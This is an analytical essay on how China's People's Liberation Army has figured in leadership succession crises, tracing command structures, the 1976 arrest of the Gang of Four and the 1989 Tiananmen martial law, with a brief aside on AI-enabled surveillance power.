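# The Chinese army's role in leadership succession crises, and how AI could change it

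## What is the PLA's place in the Party, and what would make it an arbiter?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has about two million personnel, is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It serves the Party as the US Army serves the United States, and Party leaders hold final authority over it, as Asia Society's guide *Military* (2024) explains. Since Mao Zedong died in September 1976, armed men have twice helped settle who leads the Party. They arrested the radical leaders known as the Gang of Four a month after his death, and in 1989 they crushed the Tiananmen protests while the Party's general secretary fell from power.

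Xi Jinping is 73 and holds the top post in the Party, the army and the state. If he died and two Party leaders each claimed his authority, it could be unclear whose orders the troops in Beijing would follow, because they normally obey the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body that commands the armed forces, and Xi holds that post. A succession crisis is a leadership contest that the Party's normal procedures fail to settle. The army's role in one depends on who can give it orders and whether its officers have any choice of their own. AI might change that role by reducing the number of people whose obedience a leader needs.

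### One army, two commissions

Three bodies lead the Party. The Central Committee is the largest, with 205 full members when it was selected in 2022. The Politburo ranks above it and began the same term with 24 members. The Politburo's Standing Committee ranks highest, with seven. Officers have little weight in any of the three, so the army would hardly count if a vote alone decided the succession. No general has sat on the Standing Committee since 1997, according to Asia Society, and the army usually holds two Politburo seats, one for each vice chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC).

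The Party and the state each have a CMC. The Central Committee selects the Party's and the National People's Congress (China's legislature) selects the state's, but the same people normally sit on both. Xi cut the membership from 11 to seven in 2017. *The New PLA Leadership* (McFadden, Fassler and Godby) lists the seven as Xi, two vice chairmen, the defence minister and the heads of the joint staff, political work and discipline inspection. Purges have since left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, according to AP's *China’s military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026).

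Article 93 of the state constitution, in the English text on the legal database CYRILLA, gives the commission a "chairperson responsibility system", under which the chairman personally has final authority over all military matters. The rule dates from 1982, but for a long time the army gave it little emphasis. James Mulvenon, in *The Yuan Stops Here*, a 2015 study of the phrase, found that military media began promoting it in late 2014. They contrasted it with a "vice-chairman responsibility system" under Xi's predecessors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, implying that both men had been figureheads dependent on the generals who ran the army for them. At the time, Mulvenon found the phrase only in writing about political control, not about wartime command or promotions.

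The commission's own work rules go much further, at least on paper. They are not public, but Holly Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* draws on a 2018 account of them in a Chinese journal. The chairman must approve troop operations, the appointment or removal of senior officers, and the commission's meetings and agendas. He must also sign every official document issued in the commission's name. Vice chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops. Their role is to "assist the work of the Chairman", and nothing Snape reports gives them a command of their own after his death.

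This is why the chair can outweigh the Party's top title. Deng Xiaoping held it from 1981, while Hu Yaobang and then Zhao Ziyang served as general secretary, and he was more powerful than either. Jiang Zemin kept the chair from 2002 to 2004 after leaving the Central Committee, so Hu Jintao led the Party while Jiang led its army. The top state titles bring less power. The president has the formal power to declare war, but the office carries no command of troops, and the defence ministry has no operational authority.

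The title does not guarantee obedience, though. Hu became chairman in 2004, but two vice chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, sold so many posts that they in effect had a private army inside the PLA, according to Asia Society. They also helped Jiang keep some influence over military affairs, which limited Hu's power. Hu seemed to have little control over the air force's test flight of a new stealth fighter in 2011, during a visit by the US defence secretary. An officer choosing between two claimants would therefore have to consider who actually controls appointments, as well as who is chairman.

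Having both a Party and a state military commission creates another weakness. Snape points out that the legislature confirms the state commission four to six months after the Party has chosen its own, so two different people can hold the two chairs in the meantime. Until 2017, the chairman responsibility system was in the state constitution but not in the Party's charter, so in a crisis, supporters of the state chairman could have argued that the troops had to obey him. Xi closed that gap by adding the system to the charter, but this would not help a garrison commander decide whom to obey if two rivals each claimed to be the Party's choice.

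### The troops nearest the leaders

The Central Guard Unit, which had the number 8341 in 1976, is the force closest to the top leaders. It protects them and Zhongnanhai, their compound in central Beijing, and troops who guard a leader can also detain him. The unit formally belongs to the Beijing Garrison, but in practice it is run by the Central Guard Bureau, which is part of the Party's General Office, the leaders' own staff. The bureau's deputy directors hold leading posts in the unit, and the bureau selects the bodyguards, who keep the people they protect under constant watch. One officer has at times headed both the bureau and the unit. Xi replaced the bureau's chief in his first years in power, and the South China Morning Post's *Is Xi Jinping protecting himself from an internal threat?* cites three sources who said the new chief, Major General Wang Shaojun, would also lead the unit.

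The Beijing Garrison is larger. *慰問共軍駐京部隊 中央軍委副主席張升民* (2026), in Taiwan's 自由時報, lists its tasks as protecting the capital in peacetime, covering the evacuation of the central leadership in war, counterterrorism and riot control. Its commander appears to be Chen Yuan, who took over around January 2026 after the post had been empty for almost a year. *臨危受命辦大案？*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, inferred this from a Beijing newspaper report that listed him among the garrison's leaders without giving his title. Generals from the ground forces usually hold the job, but Chen came from the armed police in Shanghai, so he is something of an outsider to the troops he leads.

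Sources disagree about who commands the garrison. Asia Society says it reports to ground force headquarters on administrative matters and takes operational orders from the Central Theater Command, while 自由時報 says it is under the direct command of the CMC. The difference would matter a good deal in a crisis, because a theater commander in the chain of command could refuse to pass a claimant's order on to the garrison, whereas under direct command whoever speaks for the CMC could give the order without going through him.

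The Central Theater Command is one of five regional headquarters that direct joint operations. It covers Beijing, Tianjin and five provinces, according to The Straits Times' *China replaces commanders overseeing Beijing, Taiwan operations* (2025), and its commander is General Han Shengyan, an air force officer whom Xi promoted in December 2025. Han can direct far more firepower than the garrison has. But the theaters only lead operations, while the separate services (ground force, navy, air force) train and equip the units, so the troops he commands do not depend on him for their careers. Most of them are also farther from Zhongnanhai than its guards are.

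The last force is the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that handles riots and internal security. Estimates of its size range from up to one million (Asia Society) to 1.5 million (South China Morning Post, *Why China’s armed police will now only take orders from Xi*). Until the end of 2017, the CMC and the State Council, China's cabinet, commanded it jointly, and local authorities could deploy it against protests. Since January 2018 it has answered to the CMC alone, so a provincial Party boss or premier who wanted to contest the succession no longer has a lawful way to call on armed men. All three officers who commanded the force between 2009 and 2025 have since fallen in disgrace, according to SBS's *중국, 전직 무장경찰 사령관 정협 위원 자격 박탈…3명 연속 낙마*.

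While the chairman is alive, having so many separate forces makes a plot difficult, because the plotters would need to win over or neutralise several commanders, any of whom could warn him. After his death, the commanders' only common superior would be what remains of the CMC, at present one general, and each commander could back a different claimant.

### Two heads for every unit

A commander shares control of his unit with a political commissar, a uniformed officer and Party official who is responsible for political discipline and ideological instruction. Both belong to the unit's Party committee, which makes important decisions collectively. Civilians can also sit on these committees. Yin Li, Beijing's Party chief, is first secretary of the Beijing Garrison's committee, and at its meeting on 14 January 2026 he told the garrison to apply the chairman responsibility system more strictly.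 His seat gives him access to the officers, but under the CMC's rules he has no power to move their troops.

Party committees must also ask higher committees for instructions and report back on how they carried them out. Snape describes how Xi revived this old practice and combined it with inspections, so that the chairman receives information and can check whether units have followed his orders. The CMC's General Office does much of this work day to day. According to NDU Press (2019), it checks compliance with the commission's directives and collects information on the rest of the military bureaucracy, and for years its key figure was Zhong Shaojun, a civilian aide Xi brought with him.

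Discipline inspectors investigate corruption and disloyalty. Their chief gained a seat on the CMC in 2017, and in 2018 the commission sent out six teams solely to check that units were implementing the chairman responsibility system. Zhang Shengmin, the only general still on the commission, ran the inspectorate for years and made his career as a political officer. Zhang Shuguang now heads it, according to ECNS's *Two senior PLA officers promoted to rank of general* (2026). As a further precaution, Xi rotates senior officers more often and pairs commanders with commissars they do not know well.

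These controls make it hard for a general acting alone to deliver his unit to a claimant. He would need the support of his commissar and probably the Party committee, and he would have to hope that nobody informed the inspectors. But the controls detect disloyalty to a known superior, so they offer little guidance when two people claim to be that superior. They may even make things worse, because if the commander leans towards one claimant and the commissar towards the other, the unit will probably do nothing until the contest is decided elsewhere.

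### Arbiter, instrument or bystander

Suppose the two claimants are A and B, and soldiers of the garrison arrest B on the first night. Whether the army chose A depends on whether the officers had a real choice between the rivals, whether they made that choice themselves, and whether the outcome would have differed without them.

If A defeats B in a leadership contest, the army was the arbiter only if the garrison commander could have backed either man, made the decision himself, and would have handed B the victory by deciding otherwise. If A was already the recognised chairman and the commander simply carried out his order, the army was A's instrument, even if its soldiers were indispensable, because a politician made the choice. If the Politburo settled the matter by a vote while the troops stayed in barracks, and neither side was counting on them, the army was a bystander.

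Ordinary language can easily blur this distinction. Asia Society credits the PLA with "a decisive role" in both 1976 and 1989. That answers the third question but not the first two, since an army can be decisive while obeying orders.

A commander can be an arbiter even if he keeps his troops in barracks. If both claimants ask the garrison for help and its commander refuses both, knowing that A already has the Central Guard Unit on his side, he has in effect chosen A. Senior generals are often politicians too. When a CMC vice chairman with a Politburo seat backs a claimant, it matters whether he is contributing his vote or his troops, and sometimes nobody, including him, will be able to tell. "The army" may also be too broad a term. A dozen officers in Beijing could decide the contest without the other two million soldiers taking part, so any claim that the PLA chose a leader should name the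 officers who chose him.

A general who can decide a succession can't necessarily govern. He can tip the balance towards one candidate and return to his headquarters the next morning, and that candidate may well dismiss him within the year. To rule himself, he would also need the police, the censors and the provincial officials to work for him. Chinese political language calls the military "the gun", law enforcement, intelligence and political discipline "the knife", and propaganda "the pen". According to Asia Society's *Security* (2024), a Party leader must dominate all three to be in charge in Beijing. The army holds the gun, but the other two depend on the cooperation of a great many civilians.

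AI-enabled power is the ability to coerce, watch, persuade or administer by using AI systems for work that previously required many people's cooperation. For example, a general who controls the capital might use software to track every senior official through cameras and phone records, which would otherwise take thousands of willing policemen.

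## Who decided the arrest of the Gang of Four in 1976?

Mao Zedong's death on 9 September 1976 left both the Party and the CMC without a chairman. Hua Guofeng was next in line, because Mao had made him first vice chairman of the Party and premier that April. But Hua had come to Beijing only in 1971 and had played no significant part in the revolution. His rivals were four radicals, Mao's widow Jiang Qing and three men with their political base in Shanghai. They had risen through the Cultural Revolution, the campaign Mao began in 1966 against supposed enemies inside the Party. Guards arrested all four on the evening of 6 October.

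Scharping (2001), in *Chinas Militär in der Kulturrevolution*, reconstructed the event from Chinese biographies and memoirs. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, drew on later memoirs and internal Party documents as well. Between them they give these posts for the main figures at the time of Mao's death:

| | Party rank | Hold over armed men |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Guofeng | First vice chairman, Standing Committee | Minister of public security, as well as premier |
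| Ye Jianying | Vice chairman, Standing Committee | Marshal, defence minister and CMC vice chairman, but off daily CMC work since February |
| Wang Dongxing | Politburo, head of the Party's General Office | Commander of the Central Guard Unit (Unit 8341) |
| Chen Xilian | Politburo | General in charge of the CMC's daily work since February |
| Zhang Chunqiao | Standing Committee | Head of the PLA's General Political Department |
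| Wang Hongwen | Vice chairman, Standing Committee | Ties to the Shanghai militia |
| Jiang Qing | Politburo | None |
| Yao Wenyuan | Politburo, propaganda chief | None |

The four had a formal foothold in the army because Zhang headed the department responsible for its political officers, but the post gave him little influence. When he got the job he asked his daughter, "If I were to go there to give a talk, who would listen?" Wang Hongwen was the only one of the four who had served in the PLA, and he finished his service as a clarinetist in a military band. Yao wrote in his diary in February 1976 that he had only a pen and "no iron". The generals had won their standing in the wars before 1949 and saw the four as journalists and upstarts.

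### Why Hua avoided a vote

The Standing Committee could not settle the matter because its four surviving members were evenly split, with Hua and Ye against Zhang and Wang Hongwen. In the full Politburo, however, Hua could rely on at least six votes against four by Torigian's count, and three more members probably leaned toward him.

Hua still did not want a vote, because the losers could have appealed to the Central Committee, where he was less sure of a majority. The plotters had a Soviet precedent in mind. In 1957 most of the top leadership in Moscow tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev, and he survived because his defence minister flew in Central Committee members on military planes, and they backed him. In late September 1976, just after Wu De, the Party boss of Beijing, argued for using a meeting to deal with the four, Vice Premier Li Xiannian asked him whether he knew how Khrushchev had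 come to power. Chen Yun, a veteran economic planner, went through the list of Central Committee members and concluded that a legal removal might fail. He and Ye repeated the count several times before they settled on force.

Ye, though a soldier, at first preferred to remove the four by civilian means. According to a close colleague, as late as 22 September he intended to wait until some time after Mao's funeral and then have an enlarged Politburo meeting criticise them. Zhang and others would have moved to lower posts and eventually out of Beijing, and Jiang Qing would have stayed on as a figurehead. Hua argued that this would not work. The four had followers in every province and controlled the media, he said, so a meeting would bring an open split, and leaving Jiang Qing free would solve nothing.

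The plotters made their plans in a series of short private visits. The sequence here comes from *Smashing the Gang of Four*, a Wikipedia article that takes many of its dates and times from an official Chinese history published in 2012. The day after Mao died, Wang Hongwen's staff began telling the provinces to report major problems to them, in the name of the Party's General Office. Hua heard of this from an official in Hunan, and he and Ye had the Politburo order it stopped. Hua then visited Li Xiannian on the pretext of a hospital check-up, stayed less than ten minutes and asked him to sound out Ye. He also asked Wang Dongxing for help, and Wang agreed. On 14 September Li called on Ye, supposedly on his way to the botanical garden. Two days later, Hua raised the problem with a larger group. Ji Dengkui, a Politburo member, suggested treating the four differently from one another, and Hua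 left him out of the plan.

On 26 September, Hua, Li and Wu De chose arrest over a vote. On 2 October, Ye visited Wang Dongxing in his office, and Hua secretly summoned Wu Zhong, the commander of the Beijing Garrison, and won his support. The plan was to prepare for about ten days after the 1 October holiday. But on the evening of 4 October, after a newspaper close to the radicals printed a threatening article, Ye urged Hua to strike first. Hua set a deadline of 6 October and told Ye to work out the details with Wang.

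### The evening of 6 October

At 3 p.m. the General Office called the Standing Committee to a meeting that evening in Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai. The agenda was the fifth volume of Mao's *Selected Works* and the site of his mausoleum. Zhang and Wang Hongwen could hardly ignore these subjects, which also gave Hua a reason to invite Yao, who was not on the Standing Committee. The guards received their tasks at 5 p.m. Wang Dongxing reached the hall at 6.30, Ye at 7.20 and Hua at 7.40.

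The guards had removed all the furniture from the hall except two sofas and put a screen across it. In Scharping's reconstruction, Hua and Ye sat on the sofas while Wang Dongxing waited behind the screen with some of his men. Zhang came in under escort and looked in vain for a seat. Hua stood up and read out a short arrest order, and the guards took Zhang away. The same happened to Wang Hongwen. The guards arrested Yao at the entrance to the building, and another team detained Jiang Qing at her residence. She wrote to Hua that she did not know whether the Central Committee had decided this.

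According to Torigian, the Central Guard Bureau planned the arrests under Wang Dongxing's direction, and his guards carried them out. Regular PLA units took no part. Only Wang Hongwen's arrest involved a struggle, and accounts of it mention several guards, so the arrests probably needed dozens of men rather than thousands.

The times come mostly from the official history, and other accounts differ on the arrivals. Scharping has Hua and Ye arriving together, and *Smashing the Gang of Four* has Zhang arriving after the other two men. Some older versions differ more sharply. The writer Han Suyin placed the arrests in the Great Hall of the People, and the historian Immanuel Hsü wrote that Wang Hongwen killed two of the men who seized him, which does not fit the usual description of a bloodless operation. The two modern reconstructions agree on Huairen Hall, the Standing Committee pretext and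 the separate arrests, and those details seem secure.

Regular soldiers became involved when the plotters took over the media. At about 10 p.m., Geng Biao, a Party official and former general, brought the director of the central radio station a written order from Hua. Men from the Beijing Garrison helped seize the radio and television stations, and Chi Haotian, a deputy commissar of the Beijing Military Region, led the takeover of *People's Daily*. Civilians also took part. *How the Guangming Daily Was Taken Over* (Sun and Sun, 2010) describes how Sun Zhongfan, an official from the Party's personnel department, helped purge that newspaper. The plotters made limited use of the army, to stop the four's allies from broadcasting their own version of events.

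Around the same time, eleven Politburo members met at Ye's residence on Yuquan Hill, in the western suburbs, until after 4 a.m. Wang Dongxing told them that the four had been preparing a coup, "so we were forced to act first." Hua offered Ye the Party chairmanship. Ye declined and proposed Hua for both the Party chair and the CMC chair, and the meeting agreed unanimously. Because the four were already in custody, a member who doubted the decision to arrest them could do little to change it. The Central Committee, which under the Party charter chooses the Politburo and its Standing Committee, did not approve the purge until July 1977, nine months later.

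Hua became CMC chairman only after the arrests, so the post was vacant when they took place. When Wu Zhong and Wang Dongxing acted for him, his claim to command them rested on his seniority in the Party and on the support of people like them.

### Shanghai gives way

The four's best remaining hope was Shanghai, where their allies ran the city and had a militia. Ma Tianshui, one of the city's leaders, later said that his fear of a civil war was why the militia received weapons after Mao's death. If Shanghai had held out long enough, the Party might have had to review the arrests at a formal meeting, which Hua had tried to prevent.

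Hua called Ma to Beijing and showed him the evidence on 7 October. Ma was not persuaded. He called the arrests a palace coup and complained that the plotters had seized the four first and would look for evidence against them afterwards. When the rest of the Shanghai leadership heard the case against the four on 13 October, some wanted to fight. Zhu Yongjia thought that if the city could close its ports and hold out for three to five years, even a defeat would inspire later generations, as the Paris Commune had. Ma answered that they did not control the army and the militia could not resist it, and the Shanghai leaders gave in.

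*Hua Kuo-feng and the Arrest of the "Gang of Four"* (Onate, 1978) notes that Beijing named a new Party leadership for Shanghai on 27 October. Its first secretary was Su Zhenhua, the navy's chief political officer. The regular army probably had its largest effect in Shanghai, although it did not have to fight there. Ma and his colleagues gave up because they expected the troops to side with Beijing.

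### What Ye's military standing added

Ye was 79 and had not run the CMC's daily affairs for eight months. Mao had given that work to Chen Xilian in February 1976 on the grounds that Ye was ill, although Ye felt quite well. Chen also backed the plot, so Hua had the support of the general who formally handled military business. Ye's value to the plot did not depend on his posts, because he was the informal leader of the old marshals and generals, and they trusted him.

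He had been using that position since at least January 1975, when he met senior commanders one by one and showed them a written record of Mao's criticisms of the four. Before Mao died, he individually warned the heads of the army, navy and air force to keep their forces stable. On 5 October 1976 he told Yang Chengwu, a deputy chief of the general staff, to stay by the telephone and keep control of the headquarters departments and the services. He also sent the air force's political commissar from hospital back to his post.

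Hua had reasons to want this insurance. He believed that the four had won over a minority of officers, and he worried about contacts between Zhang's younger brother and a tank division near Beijing. According to one story, Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, an ally of the four, also ordered an armoured division from the north-east to Beijing on 2 October, and Ye had it turned back. Scharping accepts this story, but Onate found that a Hong Kong newspaper series of October 1976, one of the two most valuable early sources on the arrests, contained no plan by Mao Yuanxin to raise an army. An attempted march on the capital would have been excellent propaganda for the winners, so its absence from the series is a reason for caution.

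Scholars disagree about how much Ye mattered. Scharping calls him the main strategist. He counts 39 people who joined or supported the coalition against the four to some degree, 19 of them soldiers, and takes the army's large share as a sign of Ye's central role. However, many people on his list knew little of the plan. Torigian thinks earlier scholars overrated Ye and underrated Hua's Party position. He cites Ye, who told Hua it would have been difficult to proceed without the go-ahead from him as first vice chairman. But Torigian also believes Hua would almost certainly not have dared to act without the army behind him. He quotes the Chinese historians Shi Yun and Li Danhui, who argue that Hua might just have managed the arrests without Ye but could not have consolidated his power afterwards.

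I find the two views easier to reconcile than they look.

Hua provided the authority for the arrests, and Ye made it likely that the troops would not intervene that night and that the generals would accept Hua as chairman in the following weeks.

### Rescue or usurpation?

The winners described the arrests as a rescue. In a joint editorial in October 1976, *People's Daily*, the Party journal *Red Flag* and the army's newspaper declared that Hua had smashed a plot to usurp power and that Mao had personally chosen him as successor. That December, Peking Review (1976) accused the four of scheming to forge Mao's "last words". *Hua Guofeng Brought Crucial Stability After the Cultural Revolution* (Zhu, 2021) still repeats the official wording that Hua and Ye acted "on behalf of the Politburo", although the Politburo voted only after the arrests.

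The best evidence in the official case was Mao's critical remarks about the four. But Mao had also said that the problem was not a big one and could wait a year or two, or longer. Officials in Shanghai asked why he had not purged the four himself if he had been criticising them since 1974.

In *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited*, Chien Liu (2016) reverses the charge of usurping power. Drawing on memoirs by people who planned and carried out the arrests, Liu argues that Hua's side usurped power by military force, while Jiang Qing's side sought it through legitimate procedures. Liu has a strong case on procedure. Ye himself called the arrests "an exceptional method that had to be used in an exceptional time", and the plotters avoided the Central Committee because they might have lost there. "Military force" is less exact, because the arrests involved only a few guards in a meeting hall,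 though soldiers did help seize the media. Hua also already held the highest surviving rank in the Party, so he was protecting his existing position as well as taking power.

Torigian agrees that the arrests broke the Party's rules, but he sees less ambition in the four. He relies on research by Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, and by Shi and Li, who found no plan by the four for a coup. The four expected to share power and, as Shih (2023) put it in a review of Torigian's book, had "no design to replace Hua Guofeng". In an older account, Hsü writes that Jiang Qing demanded the chairmanship at a Politburo meeting on 29 September. Even if she did, demanding a post at a meeting would not amount to planning a coup. Hua and his allies may still have feared one, since the Shanghai militia had weapons and Wang Hongwen had tried to take over communications with the provinces.

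All these arguments rely on the winners' testimony. The two main sources for Onate's early study were an article in *People's Daily* and the Hong Kong newspaper series, which supposedly reproduced reports that Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing gave to the Politburo on the night of the arrests. A Party official had heard a tape of the reports and told his son, who told a friend, who told the newspaper.

The later memoirs contain far more detail, but the people who wrote them often had a reputation to protect. Accounts differ, for example, on who first proposed the arrests. Scharping draws heavily on a 1990 book about Ye by Fan Shuo, published by the Central Party School. In the book, General Wang Zhen suggested removing the four to Ye in spring 1976, Ye indicated that they would have to wait until Mao was dead, and Hua joined slowly, after Ye had promised to support him as chairman. Hua told a Party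 historian that he had raised the idea first and Ye then supported it. Each version favors its own central figure, and because the conversations were private, the question may never be settled.

There are other reasons to be careful with the books about Ye. Shan Shilian (2002), in *眼底吳鉤看不休*, judges that Fan's works mostly add detail within the official propaganda framework. He found that one of them credits a poem about a trip abroad to a man who could not have travelled because he was still in political disgrace. After Hua lost power to Deng Xiaoping, the Party's 1981 resolution on its history cast him as a leader who had made many mistakes. Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, argues that this verdict distorted how people saw Hua for decades. Writers working under it had good reason to make Ye the hero of 1976. Historians who later interviewed Hua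 and his family corrected some of this, but they also depended on people who wanted to restore his reputation.

The memoirs are most believable where they embarrass the people telling the story. Nobody on the winning side gained by admitting that Chen Yun doubted the Central Committee would support them, or that Ye had first wanted a meeting. The pretext and the use of the guards are also more credible because they appear in accounts that favour different leaders. Private conversations, flattering last words and claims to have had the idea first are much less trustworthy.

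### Was the guard unit "the army"?

Wang Dongxing comes closest to being an arbiter. He had a real choice, because the four regarded him as an ally and he could have warned them. No superior in the army ordered him to help, and Hua could not have carried out the plan without Wang's guards. Shih wonders whether Wang's closeness to the leaders finally decided the matter. The four were on good terms with Ding Sheng, who commanded the Nanjing Military Region, but he was several hundred miles from Huairen Hall, too far away to help them.

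Wang's guards were PLA soldiers, but they answered to him as head of the Party's General Office, so his power over them did not come from the army's chain of command. He also sat on the Politburo, and Scharping's list of the coalition places him among the Party officials, though it gives him a general's rank. The guards' role in the arrests therefore does not show that the army as a whole chose Hua.

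Ye's case is less clear. If he had refused, Hua might have given up the plan. But the likely result would have been a delay or a risky meeting, and Ye and the generals around him were unlikely to hand the country to Jiang Qing. He helped to decide how and when the four fell, more than which side the army would support.

Hua decided to arrest the four, and he needed Wang Dongxing to carry out the arrests and Ye to keep the rest of the army behind the decision. The garrison troops at the radio stations acted for Hua, although he was not yet CMC chairman when their commander, Wu Zhong, agreed to help him. Most of the PLA stayed in barracks, and its officers did not choose as a group between two candidates. The army still mattered, because Hua was counting on its support and Shanghai surrendered for fear of it.

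## What did the army decide in 1989?

In the spring of 1989, China's leaders brought roughly 200,000 troops to Beijing, whereas the arrests of October 1976 had probably taken a few dozen guards. Several senior officers thought the army should not be there. The crisis began as a student protest and became a succession crisis because the Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using the army and lost his post.

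### Zhao, Li and the man who held the chair

Hu Yaobang, whom the Party had dismissed as general secretary in 1987, died on 15 April 1989. Students gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn him, then began to demand political reform and an end to corruption. On 26 April a *People's Daily* editorial called for a firm stand against the "disturbances". Premier Li Peng favoured that line, while Zhao wanted to soften the editorial and calm the students. The students began a hunger strike on 13 May, just before the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev arrived, and by 17 May more than a million people were in and around the square. Larry Wortzel, then a US military attaché in Beijing, gives this chronology in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Tiananmen Massacre Remembered at 30 Years*.

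Neither Zhao nor Li could send in troops on his own authority. Deng Xiaoping, who was 84, chaired the CMC but had no seat on the Politburo's Standing Committee. Zhao was the CMC's first vice chairman, formally second only to Deng. Yang Shangkun, the state president, was another vice chairman and ran the commission's business as its secretary-general. The Party elders backed Deng. They were revolutionary veterans who had mostly given up their formal posts but still expected leaders to consult them, and many had helped bring down Hu.

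Deng called the Standing Committee to his home on the afternoon of 17 May. He blamed Zhao for the continuing protests, pointing to a speech Zhao had given on 4 May, and decided on martial law. According to a summary of Li Peng's diary by the 8964 Museum, an online archive of the protests, three of the five members (Li, Yao Yilin and Qiao Shi) agreed with Deng. Hu Qili expressed concern, and only Zhao was opposed.

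In *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, Torigian (2026) writes instead that most of the committee thought martial law was a terrible idea. Both accounts could be true, because members may have kept their doubts to themselves in Deng's living room. But Li was the most committed supporter of martial law, so his diary is weak evidence of what his colleagues believed. Wortzel writes that Deng had the Politburo vote and won by sixteen to two. That is too many votes for a five-member committee, and Wortzel relies partly on *The Tiananmen Papers*, a 2001 collection of documents whose authenticity scholars dispute.

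In each version, Deng got his way without a seat on the committee. Zhao accepted the decision as legitimate and said it was "better to have a decision", but he refused to enforce it. Deng gave that job to Li, Yang and Qiao.

### The first attempt to enter Beijing

Yang passed the order to a group of military leaders on 18 May, two days before Li signed the public decree as premier. The Beijing Military Region then summoned the commanders of the units it wanted. On the morning of 19 May, Deng met the elders, three Standing Committee members and senior officers at his home, and at ten that night Li announced martial law to a hall of officials. The 8964 Museum notes that Zhao had been asked to preside, but he did not appear on the platform.

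The initial force was to be 50,000 men, according to testimony and notes from a later court-martial. It grew to between 180,000 and 250,000, according to *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014), which draws on the reporters' interviews and on internal army documents that Princeton University's library acquired. *Deng Xiaoping in 1989* (Probe International, 2025) puts the force at 200,000 and attributes the number to a report by Li Peng. These figures are for the troops mobilised around the capital, and far fewer took part in the killing.

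The troops came from at least ten group armies, formations of several divisions each. Wortzel's list includes the 38th from Hebei, the province around Beijing, and the 63rd from neighbouring Shanxi, along with airborne troops, a tank division and the Beijing Garrison. The leaders had reason to want so many different units, because if one wavered they would still have others.

The troops tried to enter Beijing from all directions on 20 May. Tens of thousands of residents came out to block the main junctions, and the soldiers did not force their way through. Wortzel watched a convoy, probably from the 38th, stand still on the western approach while people talked to the men. Chen Guang, a 17-year-old soldier in a column of 10,000, told Jacobs and Buckley that his unit sat on Chang'an Avenue for three days. Residents brought food, took the soldiers to toilets and argued with them the whole time.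 The commanders began to worry about their men's loyalty and pulled them out.

### Xu Qinxian's refusal

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles south of Beijing. He refused to lead it into the city, and for decades accounts of his refusal rested on interviews and rumour. On 25 November 2025, a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates the recording to 17 March 1990. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests and helped circulate the video, says he got it from a trustworthy source and checked its details. Two other historians of 1989, Jeremy Brown and Timothy Brook, said in The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) that they saw no reason to doubt it.

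According to the video transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu went into hospital with kidney stones around noon on 16 May, two days before he heard of any order. This corrects older accounts, including Wortzel's, in which he checked in to avoid the order. He left his hospital bed on 18 May to attend the meeting at military region headquarters. There, at about four in the afternoon, the region's political commissar and deputy commander told him to bring 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to Beijing by 20 May, with weapons and ammunition.

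Xu first asked practical questions, such as which weapons the order covered. He then disagreed with the order, arguing that this was a mass political movement and that the police and armed police should be enough. If the leaders had to use the field army, he said, they should keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He warned that armed soldiers in a crowd would not be able to tell good people from bad, and that a commander who handled the task poorly would become "a sinner in history". He suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC discuss the matter first, and said the National People's Congress could too. When his superiors pressed him, he replied that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

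But he did pass on the order. He telephoned the 38th's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, and told him that he did not want to take part. At the trial he said he had thought the unit should obey and had been speaking only for himself. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops, and by Torigian's account he began giving instructions. He didn't know that Yang Shangkun had decided the night before to remove him. He was formally dismissed on 23 May, according to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The court sentenced him to five years in prison, and he died in 2021.

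The recording does not settle the most political question, which is whether Xu challenged the Party's command of the army. Several officers testified that he had called it inappropriate to issue such an order in the Party's name, but Xu denied it. He had an obvious reason to play down his words, and the prosecutors had reason to exaggerate them because the leaders wanted to make an example of him. Torigian guesses that Xu mentioned the legislature but did not dispute the Party's right to command, which fits the rest of Xu's testimony. According to the same organisation's summary of the case, Xu also refused to sign a deployment order, but nothing in the transcript supports this. His superiors gave him the order orally, and he said that a written one could follow later.

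Removing Xu did not slow his unit for long. The 38th took part in the failed entry of 20 May without him, and its officers then had to meet to condemn him and pledge obedience. In June the 38th returned under a new commander and earned a reputation for brutality on its way into the city, because it fired on onlookers as well as on residents who tried to stop it. One man riding with it recalled that the soldiers first fired into the air and later aimed at the crowd.

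### Letters, delays and a broken radio

Xu was unusual in refusing his superiors in person, but many other officers also had doubts. Seven retired generals signed a letter asking the leadership to keep the army out of the city, and two retired marshals also appealed for a peaceful solution. Zhang Gang, a former Party researcher, told Jacobs and Buckley that an army colonel, Wang Dong, had organised the generals' letter and dictated it to him by telephone. Zhang's friends copied it and spread it around Beijing, where few people could tell whether it was real.

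Jiang Lin, an army journalist, tried to get the letter published by reading it to an editor at *People's Daily*. She says in *30 Years After Tiananmen, a Chinese Military Insider Warns* (Buckley, 2019) that the newspaper dropped it because one signatory objected that it was not meant for the public. The generals wanted to change Deng's mind, but at least one of them did not want to oppose him publicly. They were also retired, so they had no troops to withhold.

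Some serving officers resisted by stalling. Xu Feng, commander of the 116th Division, heard about the bloodshed on the night of 3 June and kept his men in the eastern suburbs. When headquarters repeatedly called to ask where the division was, he pretended the radio had broken. British attachés also reported that a unit from the 28th Group Army had handed its weapons to demonstrators.

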